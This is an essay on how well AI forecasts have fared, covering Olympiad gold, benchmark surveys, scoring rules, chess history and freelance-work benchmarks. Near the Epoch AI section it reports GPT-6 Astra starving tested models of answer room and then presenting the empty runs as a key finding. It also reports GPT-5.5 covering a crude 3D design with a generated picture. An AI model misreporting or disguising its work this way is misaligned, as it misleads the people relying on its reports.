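Graders can check whether a proof is correct, but they can't see how a company's model produced it. The IMO's president said in 2025 that the organisation could not validate the methods, the computing power used or whether humans had helped. Anyone scoring a mechanism forecast therefore has to rely on what the company discloses. Luong and Lockhart mention that Google gave its model a collection of good solutions and some general tips on Olympiad problems. Epoch AI thought it plausible that AlphaProof had generated some of the model's training data. If so, the formal approach contributed to the natural-language win.

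A condition about method could easily have reversed the outcome of the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet. Christiano had borrowed his definition from the Grand Challenge, whose proposed rules called for formal proofs and open-source software. Neither Google's nor OpenAI's model met those conditions. Yudkowsky had objected early on to the open-source rule as a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said he was predicting the technical capability. In comments on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano later summarised his question as whether an AI built before the contest could get gold. The market resolved to yes, and he confirmed the result.

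### Scores on benchmarks

Most capability forecasts about AI concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a numerical score. Forecasters have often been wrong about how quickly the scores would rise. One of the clearest examples is MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. In August 2021, when the best models scored about 7 percent, professional forecasters predicted 12.7 percent for June 2022. By the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva had scored 50 percent, roughly what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

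Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned these forecasts. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he recalls that the first year's results fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions, meaning that they had considered such fast progress very unlikely. Steinhardt and the experts he spoke to had also expected less progress. The forecasters didn't have to predict how a model would solve the problems, and they were looking less than a year ahead, but they were still off by about three years.

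The 2022 tournament shows a similar pattern over a longer period. Experts had given probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 percent to the scores that models eventually reached on MATH, MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). Superforecasters had given 9, 7 and 20 percent. Both groups were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so general doubt about technology does not explain their low probabilities for AI. Across all subjects, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

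The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey for 2025 that had better results. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 forecasters, most of whom had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. The forecasters expected fast progress, and half thought machines would outperform humans at every task by 2030.

| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
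|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
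| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though some were too high and others too low. The two forecasts about impacts were less accurate, with revenue nearly double the forecast and public concern less than a third of it. The forecasters had some help with the benchmarks, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and o3 raised the FrontierMath record from 2 to 24 percent. To be accurate, anyone who answered after that had to predict a further rise of 16 points instead of 38.

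Some questions in the survey depended on how OpenAI would classify its own models' risks. Forecasters gave a 30 percent chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high", and it did. Forecasters had doubted that models could invent new threats, which Epoch AI thinks was correct, but had overlooked that models could help novices with existing ones. A capability forecast that relies on a company's own scale can also become impossible to score. This happened to a question about persuasion when OpenAI dropped the category.

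Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, checked 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public expected the least progress, AI experts were closer, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but he still underestimated progress on FrontierMath. When he joined a panel in August 2025, he forecast that AI would score 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

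The AI Digest's forecasters predicted that 40 percent almost exactly. Many months after they did, Todd predicted a lower score for a year later. Both forecast the same capability, so the wording can't explain the difference. Todd gives two reasons for his error. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent as tiny, but on the curve that such scores tend to follow, it is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

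In March 2025, Todd had also made a mechanism forecast, and it did better than his numbers. He argued that progress came from four sources and that all four would keep working through 2028:

- pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data;
- reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error;
- giving a model more computing time to think about each question;
- scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent.

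All four sources of progress have kept working so far. He correctly predicted what would drive progress but underestimated how much progress there would be. His forecast was easier to get right because the four sources were already working in early 2025, but many people at the time expected at least one of them to run out.

Some capability forecasts were too optimistic, and bold public statements have a different record from surveys. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of five settled predictions as missed. One is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Another is a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by late 2025. Five famous predictions are a poor sample, and some of them mix what AI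 can do with how widely people use it. The scenario *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Progress on its measurable predictions was about 65 percent of the forecast pace, or 75 percent in a later estimate by its co-authors Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

### Milestones that limited the method

Some questions in a 2016 survey restricted how a machine could reach a goal, which gives another way to separate capability forecasts from mechanism forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 352 machine-learning researchers surveyed gave dates for 32 milestones and expected 20 of them within ten years. Many milestones named only a result, such as playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker or writing a high-school history essay that would get a good grade.

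Other milestones also limited how much training a program could have. One was for a program to beat the best Go players after practising on no more games than they had played. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned from millions of games, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. Another was for a program to outplay novices at half of a set of Atari video games after 20 minutes of practice. These limits are conditions on the mechanism for someone who only wants a strong opponent, but for someone with little data, learning from a few examples is itself the capability.

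*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) checked the list of milestones at the start of 2022. The respondents' answers implied that about 3.9 milestones would have been reached by then, with a plausible range of one to seven. Two had been. A program beat top poker players in 2019, and another beat the human standard on the full set of Atari games in 2020. Neither milestone limited how much the program could practise, and the Atari program needed tens of billions of frames of play, equivalent to decades of continuous gaming.

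The total was close enough to the forecast that chance could explain the difference, but some of the individual dates were far off. Respondents gave the Atari milestone a 50% chance of happening by late 2033, which was 13 years after it happened. A total can make forecasters look more accurate than they were, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

A condition about method can also delay a milestone that AI seems to have passed. In January 2019, DeepMind showed that its AlphaStar program had beaten a leading professional 5–0 at the strategy game StarCraft II. But the survey's StarCraft milestone was not one of the two met by 2022. It required a program to beat the best players at least half the time while seeing only a video of the screen, as a person does. In those matches, AlphaStar received data directly from the game.

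Language models have since met several of the open milestones, including writing the history essay and short Python programs. Progress on the Go milestone has been much less visible, probably because few people need a program that learns Go from so few games. Forecasters who add a restriction have to predict both whether the restricted version is possible and whether anyone will work on it.

### Hand-written rules, copied brains and larger networks

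For decades, many researchers expected to build intelligence from symbols and rules written by hand. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued in 1976 that a system for manipulating symbols has all the means general intelligence requires. Their claim is hard to score, since a neural network also runs on a computer that manipulates symbols. Douglas Lenat made a clearer forecast about his Cyc project, which began in 1984. His team typed in common-sense facts and rules, and he expected the program to know enough after about a decade to learn mostly by reading.

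Cyc grew to millions of entries and found some commercial uses, but it never learned to read general text. Language models learned to answer most everyday common-sense questions by training on text that nobody had turned into rules. Lenat responded in a 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which proposed combining the two approaches to make language models more trustworthy. A similar combination has worked in mathematics, where AlphaProof paired a language model with Lean's strict proof checking. The forecast that hand-written rules would be the main route to intelligence failed, but symbolic methods remain useful as a component of AI systems.

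Another group expected researchers to copy the brain. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a conference audience that a human brain could be built "in 10 years". The Human Brain Project, which Markram later helped found with European Union funding, ended in 2023 without a working copy. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argued that brain emulations, computer copies of particular people's brains, would probably arrive before other machines reached human level. Hanson mostly predicted an order, so no firm date would prove the forecast wrong, but it looks much less likely now than in 2016.

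The AI mechanism forecast with the best record is that neural networks would keep improving with more data and computing power. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as training grows. Before training GPT-4, the company used that pattern to accurately forecast the model's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Like the cost curves for solar panels, though, this forecast extended a measured trend for one technical approach. It also predicted only the model's error, and forecasters can't tell from that which tasks a model will be able to do.

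People who doubted scaling were sometimes partly right about what else would be necessary. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", a 2021 paper that Steinhardt co-wrote, argued that making models larger would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning, and that the field would probably need new algorithms. The next year, Minerva scored 50 percent on MATH. Minerva was a large language model with extra training on scientific text, and it worked through each problem many times and chose its most common answer. Whether that counts as scaling or as a new algorithm is debatable. Later models that did much better also relied on reinforcement learning, which looks more like the kind of new algorithm the paper had called for.

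### What language models could not do

Some people who made mechanism forecasts predicted that language models would never manage a specific task. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that pushing a table also moves an object resting on it. His reason was that no text explains this. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 correctly answered a question about this example before the end of the year. LeCun has continued to argue that language models understand the physical world poorly, which is a broader claim that one correct answer can't refute.

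Marcus has made many such claims, with mixed results. In late 2022 he predicted that GPT-4 would still invent facts and reason unreliably, and it did. He was wrong about mathematics. Todd recounts that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast AI's coming breakthrough in the subject in July 2025, Marcus called this "pure fantasy". According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. When a later model passes one of his published tests, Marcus often replies that its makers may have trained on the example and that new failures are easy to find.

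Many others shared Marcus's doubts about AI in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of that kind was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027, thinking there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with genuinely new ideas. That guess about how the models worked led to a poor capability forecast.

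Claiming that language models will never do X is risky because the claim is false if any way of extending them works. Since 2022 companies have added step-by-step reasoning, tools and reinforcement learning to language models, and it isn't always clear whether the result is still what the person making the claim meant by a language model. People also mostly remember the claims that failed, so nobody knows how often such claims have been right.

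A dated list of tasks is easier to score. One list for 2026 included tasks that AI could not yet do but probably would by the end of the year, and others that would probably still be out of reach. About four in five predictions in each group were expected to be right. The list included solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad. The review *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) considers a harder task, making a film of more than ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry, and concludes that it would not be very surprising if AI managed that by the end of the year.

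### Sixty-nine predictions, sorted again

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with predictions for the next 12 months and grades them a year later. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists all 69 predictions graded so far, with the original wording and a reason for each verdict. There are 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. *AI predictions for 2027* sorts them by topic, such as policy or hardware, while the table below sorts them by kind of forecast. The labels in the table are an interpretation that the State of AI Report has not endorsed. A prediction that named both a capability and a method counts as a mechanism forecast if achieving the capability by another method would have made the prediction false.

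| Kind | Graded | Hits | Partial | Misses | Score with half credit for partial hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 63% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 63% |
| Other (business, policy, adoption and so on) | 53 | 24 | 11 | 18 | 56% |

Capability and mechanism forecasts got the same score, but four capability forecasts are far too few for a comparison. The two that came true were that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests and that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper written by an AI. A third, that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish, was partly right. The fourth, that a drug discovered with machine learning would succeed in trials by 2019, was wrong.

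Three more predictions named an organisation and a field in which it would make a "major breakthrough", without saying what the breakthrough would let anyone do, so they count as "other" here. Two were hits and one was a miss, so counting them as capability predictions would raise the capability score only to 64 percent.

Several of the State of AI Report's correct mechanism forecasts were about transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. In 2020 the report predicted that networks using attention, the central technique in transformers, would move from language into computer vision and achieve the best results there. Google's Vision Transformer soon did. The report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) suggests that this was probably its most consequential correct forecast. Its incorrect forecasts include one that DeepMind would train a particular kind of model with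 ten billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside a network) and another that the software framework JAX would grow to 5 percent of new machine-learning projects.

The authors scored some of the mechanism forecasts generously. One was that small hybrid networks would match the best image classifier with a tenth of the parameters. The network they accepted had about a fifth of the parameters and was slightly less accurate. Another forecast required ten times as much training data as an earlier model, but the reported figures give a little over nine times as much. A third was that programs using transformers would surpass human performance in rich game worlds, and the authors counted "progress in this direction" as a hit. If those three were counted as misses, only four of the 12 mechanism forecasts would have come true.

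The State of AI Report (2026) asks readers to treat its partial grades "with appropriate suspicion" because it grades its own predictions, but these examples suggest that some full hits deserve suspicion too. The report says its misses had more to do with timing than with direction. For example, its authors predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but it took longer.

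The one-year horizon probably also helped the mechanism forecasts. A method that will lead the field next year often already exists in some laboratory, and researchers had been trying attention on images before the prediction about vision appeared. People who forecast the technology of 2000 from the 1960s didn't have this advantage. But mechanism forecasts can fail even at short range. In June 2025, the people following AI mathematics most closely knew about both formal systems and language models, and most of them seem to have backed the wrong one.

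## Does a more robust forecast say less?

Predicting that some AI would win gold at the 2025 Olympiad was safer than predicting that AlphaProof would, because the general forecast ruled out less. The philosopher Karl Popper, who doubted that anyone could predict discoveries, applied this idea to claims in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that the more information a claim contains, the less probable it is. He thought scientists should want claims that are informative, and therefore improbable, but close to the truth. His model for such a claim was Einstein's prediction that massive bodies bend light. It seemed very unlikely under the physics of the time, but Arthur Eddington's observations supported it in 1919.

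Suppose 100 forecasts each name a method, and 30 of them come true. Deleting the methods turns "satellites will let people phone anywhere in the world" into "people will be able to phone anywhere in the world". The 30 hits remain hits, and some of the 70 misses may become hits because another method worked. This edit can't lower the hit rate and may raise it a good deal, yet it requires no knowledge of technology. A higher hit rate for capability forecasts than for the mechanism forecasts that imply them is therefore not evidence of skill.

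This guarantee applies only to matched pairs, where one forecast implies the other, so it doesn't make a forecast of human hibernation safer than a forecast of satellite television. It also reverses for negative forecasts. "No language model will win gold by 2025" names the method and is safer than "no AI will win gold by 2025" because it rules out less.

### Measuring the gain over a baseline

A fairer comparison measures how much each forecast improved on the baseline, the probability that informed people would have given anyway. Under one common scoring rule, if the event happens, the forecaster scores log₂(forecast ÷ baseline) bits, so a forecast of twice the baseline scores one bit. If the event doesn't happen, the forecaster scores log₂((1 − forecast) ÷ (1 − baseline)) bits, which is negative for any forecast above the baseline. A forecast equal to the baseline scores zero either way.

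In a hypothetical example, one forecast gives a capability a probability of 0.80 when the baseline is 0.70, and another gives a mechanism a probability of 0.30 when the baseline is 0.05.

| | If it happens | If it doesn't | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | log₂(0.80 ÷ 0.70) = +0.19 | log₂(0.20 ÷ 0.30) = −0.58 | 0.80 × 0.19 − 0.20 × 0.58 ≈ 0.04 bits |
| Mechanism | log₂(0.30 ÷ 0.05) = +2.58 | log₂(0.70 ÷ 0.95) = −0.44 | 0.30 × 2.58 − 0.70 × 0.44 ≈ 0.47 bits |

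The last column assumes that both forecasters are calibrated, so the capability arrives 80 percent of the time and the mechanism 30 percent. The mechanism forecast still scores about twelve times as high on average, even though the mechanism fails to appear 70 percent of the time. It also does better on the Brier score, with an expected improvement over the baseline of 0.06, compared with 0.01 for the capability forecast.

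The result depends heavily on the baselines.

| Forecast | Baseline | Expected gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Capability, 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Capability, 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Mechanism, 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Mechanism, 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Mechanism, 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Mechanism, 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

If the mechanism's baseline stays at 0.05, the capability forecast scores higher whenever its own baseline is below about 0.41. A capability forecast is therefore very informative when most informed people doubt the capability. For example, Yudkowsky's Olympiad forecast of at least 16 percent named no method, but it gained at least 2.8 bits over the superforecasters' 2.3 percent when AI won. If no AI had won, a forecast of 16 percent would have lost only about 0.2 bits relative to theirs.

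Old forecasts seldom come with baselines, so someone has to guess them afterwards. The guess matters a great deal for mechanisms. Few people can say whether informed people in 1964 gave a device a 2 percent or a 10 percent chance, and the expected gain is nearly four times as large with a 2 percent baseline as with a 10 percent one.

The score also depends on calibration. The mechanism forecaster in the example beats the baseline only if such forecasts come true more than about 15 percent of the time. If the baseline of 5 percent was right, the forecaster loses an average of 0.29 bits per forecast. Boldness alone doesn't improve the score, which fits Popper's condition that an improbable claim should also come close to the truth. The capability forecaster has less room for error in one respect, because forecasts made at 0.80 must come true more than 75 percent of the time to beat a baseline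 of 0.70.

One person can also make both forecasts, assigning a probability of 0.30 to the capability arriving by the named mechanism, 0.50 to its arriving some other way, and 0.20 to its not arriving. In this example, the combined forecast provides 0.469 bits of information, compared with 0.467 for the mechanism forecast alone, so almost all the information is about how the capability arrives.

Bits measure how surprising a correct forecast is, which may have little to do with how useful it is. In 1937, an airport deciding what equipment to buy needed to know whether radio beams or heaters would become the usual way to land aircraft in fog. An airline deciding whether to plan for winter flights needed to know only whether aircraft would be able to land in fog, so the mechanism forecast's extra information was worth very little to it. Popper's preference for improbable claims also suits scientists,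 who can replace a refuted theory, better than it suits a planner who can build only one runway.

### General but easy to refute

A forecast can leave the method open without being vague. "By the end of 2035, shops will sell a lamp that gives at least 250 lumens per watt" allows any kind of lamp, but checking the catalogues in January 2036 could show it to be false. Popper insisted that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". He complained that psychoanalysts never did this and could explain any behaviour.

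In *Edge Master Class 2015*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), who ran large forecasting tournaments, made a similar complaint about well-known commentators. He said they have learned to appear to make risky predictions without doing so, by describing a vivid outcome but leaving out the conditions, the time frame or the likelihood. He conceded that this is partly rational, since the world is full of surprises and commentators have reputations to protect. His tournaments required explicit probabilities, well-defined outcomes and deadlines. When his team wanted to compare prominent commentators with superforecasters, it first had to find a way to get scorable forecasts from the commentators, because they "rarely make testable claims" (Good Judgment Project, *Revolutionizing the interviewing of alpha pundits*, 2015).

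A vaguely worded forecast can earn a positive or negative score depending on how its words are interpreted. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes a poll that asked workshop participants what probability "fair chance" meant. Their answers ranged from 15 to 75 percent, with a median of 60. According to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, military advisers told President Kennedy in 1961 that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had a fair chance of success, and the man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against. The invasion failed. Against a baseline of 50 percent, his intended 25 percent would gain 0.58 bits, while the participants' median of 60 percent would lose 0.32.

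A forecast can also give a firm likelihood for a vaguely defined event. In 2007 Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would get "any significant market share". He didn't say which market. According to a book summary from Shortform, the iPhone's share was 42 percent of American smartphones but 6 percent of all mobile phones worldwide. Ballmer himself admitted in 2009 that he had seriously underestimated the iPhone.

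Researchers can partly repair such forecasts. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* proposes having readers estimate the probability an author seems to have had in mind, then scoring that number. Studies can then include forecasts they would otherwise have to leave out. But the "fair chance" poll suggests how much the score might depend on the readers. Mullins's analysts faced a similar problem when they rated how much interpretation each verdict had needed.

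### Eventually and never

Leaving out the deadline also protects a forecast that something will happen from being proved wrong. "AI will eventually run a profitable company without human help" can come true, but it can't be marked false on any date. "AI will never run a profitable company without human help" can be refuted by one such company but never confirmed. If someone scores a list of undated forecasts after 20 years, every settled "eventually" forecast will therefore be a hit, and every settled "never" forecast will be a miss.

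Simon and Newell's chess prediction shows how much a date adds to a forecast. In 1958 they predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years, according to *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell* on the anonymous website AGIRecord. In 1968 the best programs were still well below master level, and no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Without the words "within ten years", people would probably remember the forecast as a success.

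Forecasters who don't know when something will happen can still give a probability for each of several dates, such as 10 percent by 2030, 40 percent by 2040 and 70 percent by 2060. Each of these is a separate forecast that someone can score, the first of them by 2030.

Making a forecast more precise can also change what it claims. Someone who said in 1970 that computers would improve more than rockets over the next 50 years was clearly right, and the forecast was useful. But it's surprisingly hard to turn it into a question with exact rules. Cost per kilogram in orbit and calculations per dollar have different units, and counting sales would favour computers simply because they are small. Any exact measure is a proxy for the broader claim, so a forecaster can predict the measure correctly even when the claim is wrong.

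### What winning at chess was supposed to show

In their 1958 paper "Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity", Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They cared about general intelligence, but nobody could measure that in a machine. They used chess as a proxy because people could see whether a machine won or lost.

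They had a good reason to expect a strong chess program to think somewhat like a person. A program can in principle choose a move by working through every continuation to the end of the game, but Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated that there are about 10^120 possible games. The Computer History Museum notes that researchers recognised very early that this brute-force search would not work on their computers. Shannon pointed out that a program could use human knowledge of the game to discard most continuations quickly, and Newell and Simon proposed heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. The program they built with Shaw at RAND was meant to imitate how grandmasters play, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's.

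Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, relied on search far more than Newell, Shaw and Simon had expected. It considered each of its possible moves, each reply to those, and so on to a certain depth. It then scored each resulting position using a formula based on features such as the remaining pieces and the safety of the king. Working backwards from these scores, it chose its move by assuming that each side would always play its best move.

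A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking 12 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, means examining about 3 × 10^18 positions. Deep Blue could examine up to about 200 million positions a second, so this would take it more than 500 years. But a program can use alpha–beta pruning, which skips a line once it finds an opponent's reply good enough to rule that line out. If the program looks at the best moves first, pruning cuts the number to roughly 4 billion positions, which would take Deep Blue about 18 seconds. Deep Blue's pruning wasn't perfect, but it usually reached about that depth in the few minutes it had for each move, and it looked much further ahead along forcing lines.

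IBM's team also put a lot of human knowledge into Deep Blue. Grandmasters helped prepare its openings and adjust its scoring formula, so "brute force" is a slightly unfair description. But none of that knowledge was useful outside chess, and Deep Blue could not have learned even draughts.

Computers reached the predicted level of chess 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline, but without the general intelligence that it was supposed to show. The mistake was an unstated forecast about mechanisms, that any machine able to play well would have to use general intelligence. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, explained the problem well when he wrote that playing chess "requires certain intellectual mechanisms and not others", in a passage that the Chess Programming Wiki's *Artificial Intelligence* reprints. He still liked a Russian colleague's description of chess as the Drosophila of AI,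 after the fruit fly that geneticists use to study inheritance, but he complained that the competition to win had crowded out the science, as if geneticists had bred fruit flies for races.

*Intellectual Issues in the History of AI* (Newell, 1983) says that a historian could follow AI through the tasks that programs perform, such as playing games or diagnosing disease. Newell described the functions an intelligent system needs, including recognition and acquiring knowledge, as "almost orthogonal" to those tasks. He thought that any intellectual task of sufficient scope requires all of these functions. On that view, chess was too narrow to require them all.

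The same capability can be evidence of different things depending on how a machine achieves it. In 2017 another program, DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself and beat the leading conventional program while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second. The same method also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi. A forecast of superhuman machine chess had already come true 20 years earlier, but AlphaZero was much better evidence that machines could learn new skills.

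### Exams and freelance projects

A forecast of an AI system's exam score gives the reader a clear number but leaves open what else the system will be able to do. People who can answer hard questions in many academic subjects can usually do a good deal of skilled work, or learn to, and employers rely on this connection when they ask about degrees. But the connection comes from how people acquire knowledge, and an AI system may acquire it differently.

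One way to find out is to give AI the work itself. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) assembled 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and input files, and may use any design or software. Three people compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

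In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. The agents failed in basic ways, delivering corrupt files, drawing childlike pictures and, in one case, making a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues contrasted these results with AI's rapid progress on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Scores have risen quickly since then. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, even though it refused to answer 9 percent of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the same model completed 15.8 percent of the Remote Labor Index. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives results for a later model.

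| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% (with tools) | 41.3% |

The two columns use different scales, so Fable 5.2's 33-point gap doesn't mean it is 33 points worse at work than at exams. But the exam score would have been a poor guide to how much paid work a model could do. Fable 5 got more than half the exam right but failed five out of six projects. Both scores rose together, though, and anyone who concluded from the 2.5 percent that agents would remain far from useful was wrong within about a year. Some of the rise came from better software around the models. For the tests of Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its drafts.

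A proxy can rank systems correctly and still give a badly wrong estimate of how good they are. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, the judge put the systems in nearly the right order but passed far too many projects. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and supply a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but the model had made it with an image generator, and evaluators had to open the design file to see that the 3D design was a crude, untextured shape.

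The time a task takes a person is another common proxy for difficulty, and it also failed here. Models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. They took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but couldn't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

Epoch AI found a similar gap on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models regular tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a key finding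 about those models. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newest models still did not meet the standard for an employee.

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is. Designers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do instead of by what people can do, they choose tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models to do well on the benchmark. The last reason is similar to McCarthy's complaint about fruit-fly races. However, Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and the staff now partly automate that task.

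The Remote Labor Index is also a proxy, though a much closer one. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to clients or working in a team, along with anything evaluators could not easily check in a web browser. They point out that a system could complete all 240 projects and still do worse than people at the excluded work. A forecast that AI will score 90 percent on the index by a given date would allow for any method and be easy to refute, but it would not be a forecast that AI will replace 90 percent of remote workers.

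### Restricting the method to protect the meaning

One response to the chess problem is to put some of the mechanism back into the forecast. Suppose Newell, Shaw and Simon had specified a machine that beats the world champion while examining no more than a few hundred positions per move, a generous estimate for a human grandmaster. Neither Deep Blue nor AlphaZero would have counted. Winning under that limit would have required something closer to the judgement they believed chess demanded.

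The limits on practice in the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers served the same purpose. Keeping test questions secret is a milder restriction of the same kind, since it stops a system from passing by memorizing the answers. Mazeika and colleagues kept 230 of their 240 projects private for this reason.

But a restriction protects a forecast's meaning only against the shortcuts its author has thought of. In 2024, DeepMind researchers described a neural network that played fast chess online at grandmaster level without searching ahead, so it would satisfy the rule about a few hundred positions. The network had learned from billions of examples in which a conventional chess program had evaluated the moves, so the search had happened before the game instead of during it. Whether this counts as judgement is debatable, and it isn't what people in 1958 had in mind.

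Restrictions also make a forecast more likely to fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. The earlier capability had a forecast of 0.80 and a baseline of 0.70. If there is an independent one-in-ten chance that the first system to succeed breaks some incidental rule, such as a requirement to publish its code, both probabilities fall by a tenth, to 0.72 and 0.63. The forecaster's expected gain falls from 0.037 bits to 0.026, because the result now depends partly on whether the system breaks the rule, which no one knew in advance. Each further rule of this sort reduces the gain again.

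So a restriction is worth including if people would draw a different conclusion from a success that broke it. The limit on positions is worth including because Newell, Shaw and Simon would have learned little about the mind from a win by pure calculation. People who only want to know what AI can do don't need a rule about open-source code. Forecasters can also make the proxy broader, so that no single shortcut works on all of it. Some questions on the forecasting site Metaculus do this by requiring one system to pass several unrelated tests, though each test adds its own rules and chance of a technical failure.

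Simon and Newell also attached a condition to their chess forecast, predicting a computer champion "unless the rules bar it from competition". Nobody has ever let a computer play for the world title, so someone who reads the condition literally could excuse the forecast for missing its 1968 deadline and also give it no credit for Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997.

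## How should AI timeline questions be framed?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, usually given as a probability for each year. The choice of level can move the forecast date by decades. It usually works best to ask about a capability, name a test for it, and ask about impacts separately, because impacts also depend on prices, laws and what people want. Understanding mechanisms helps more with answering a timeline question than with wording it.

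### What the date refers to

Holden Karnofsky proposed the term "transformative AI" in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, later made this more concrete by picturing a world economy that grows about ten times as fast as today's 2 to 3 percent a year. Such growth is an impact of AI, so it could fail to happen for reasons unrelated to what AI can do, such as a government ban or a shortage of chips to run the systems.

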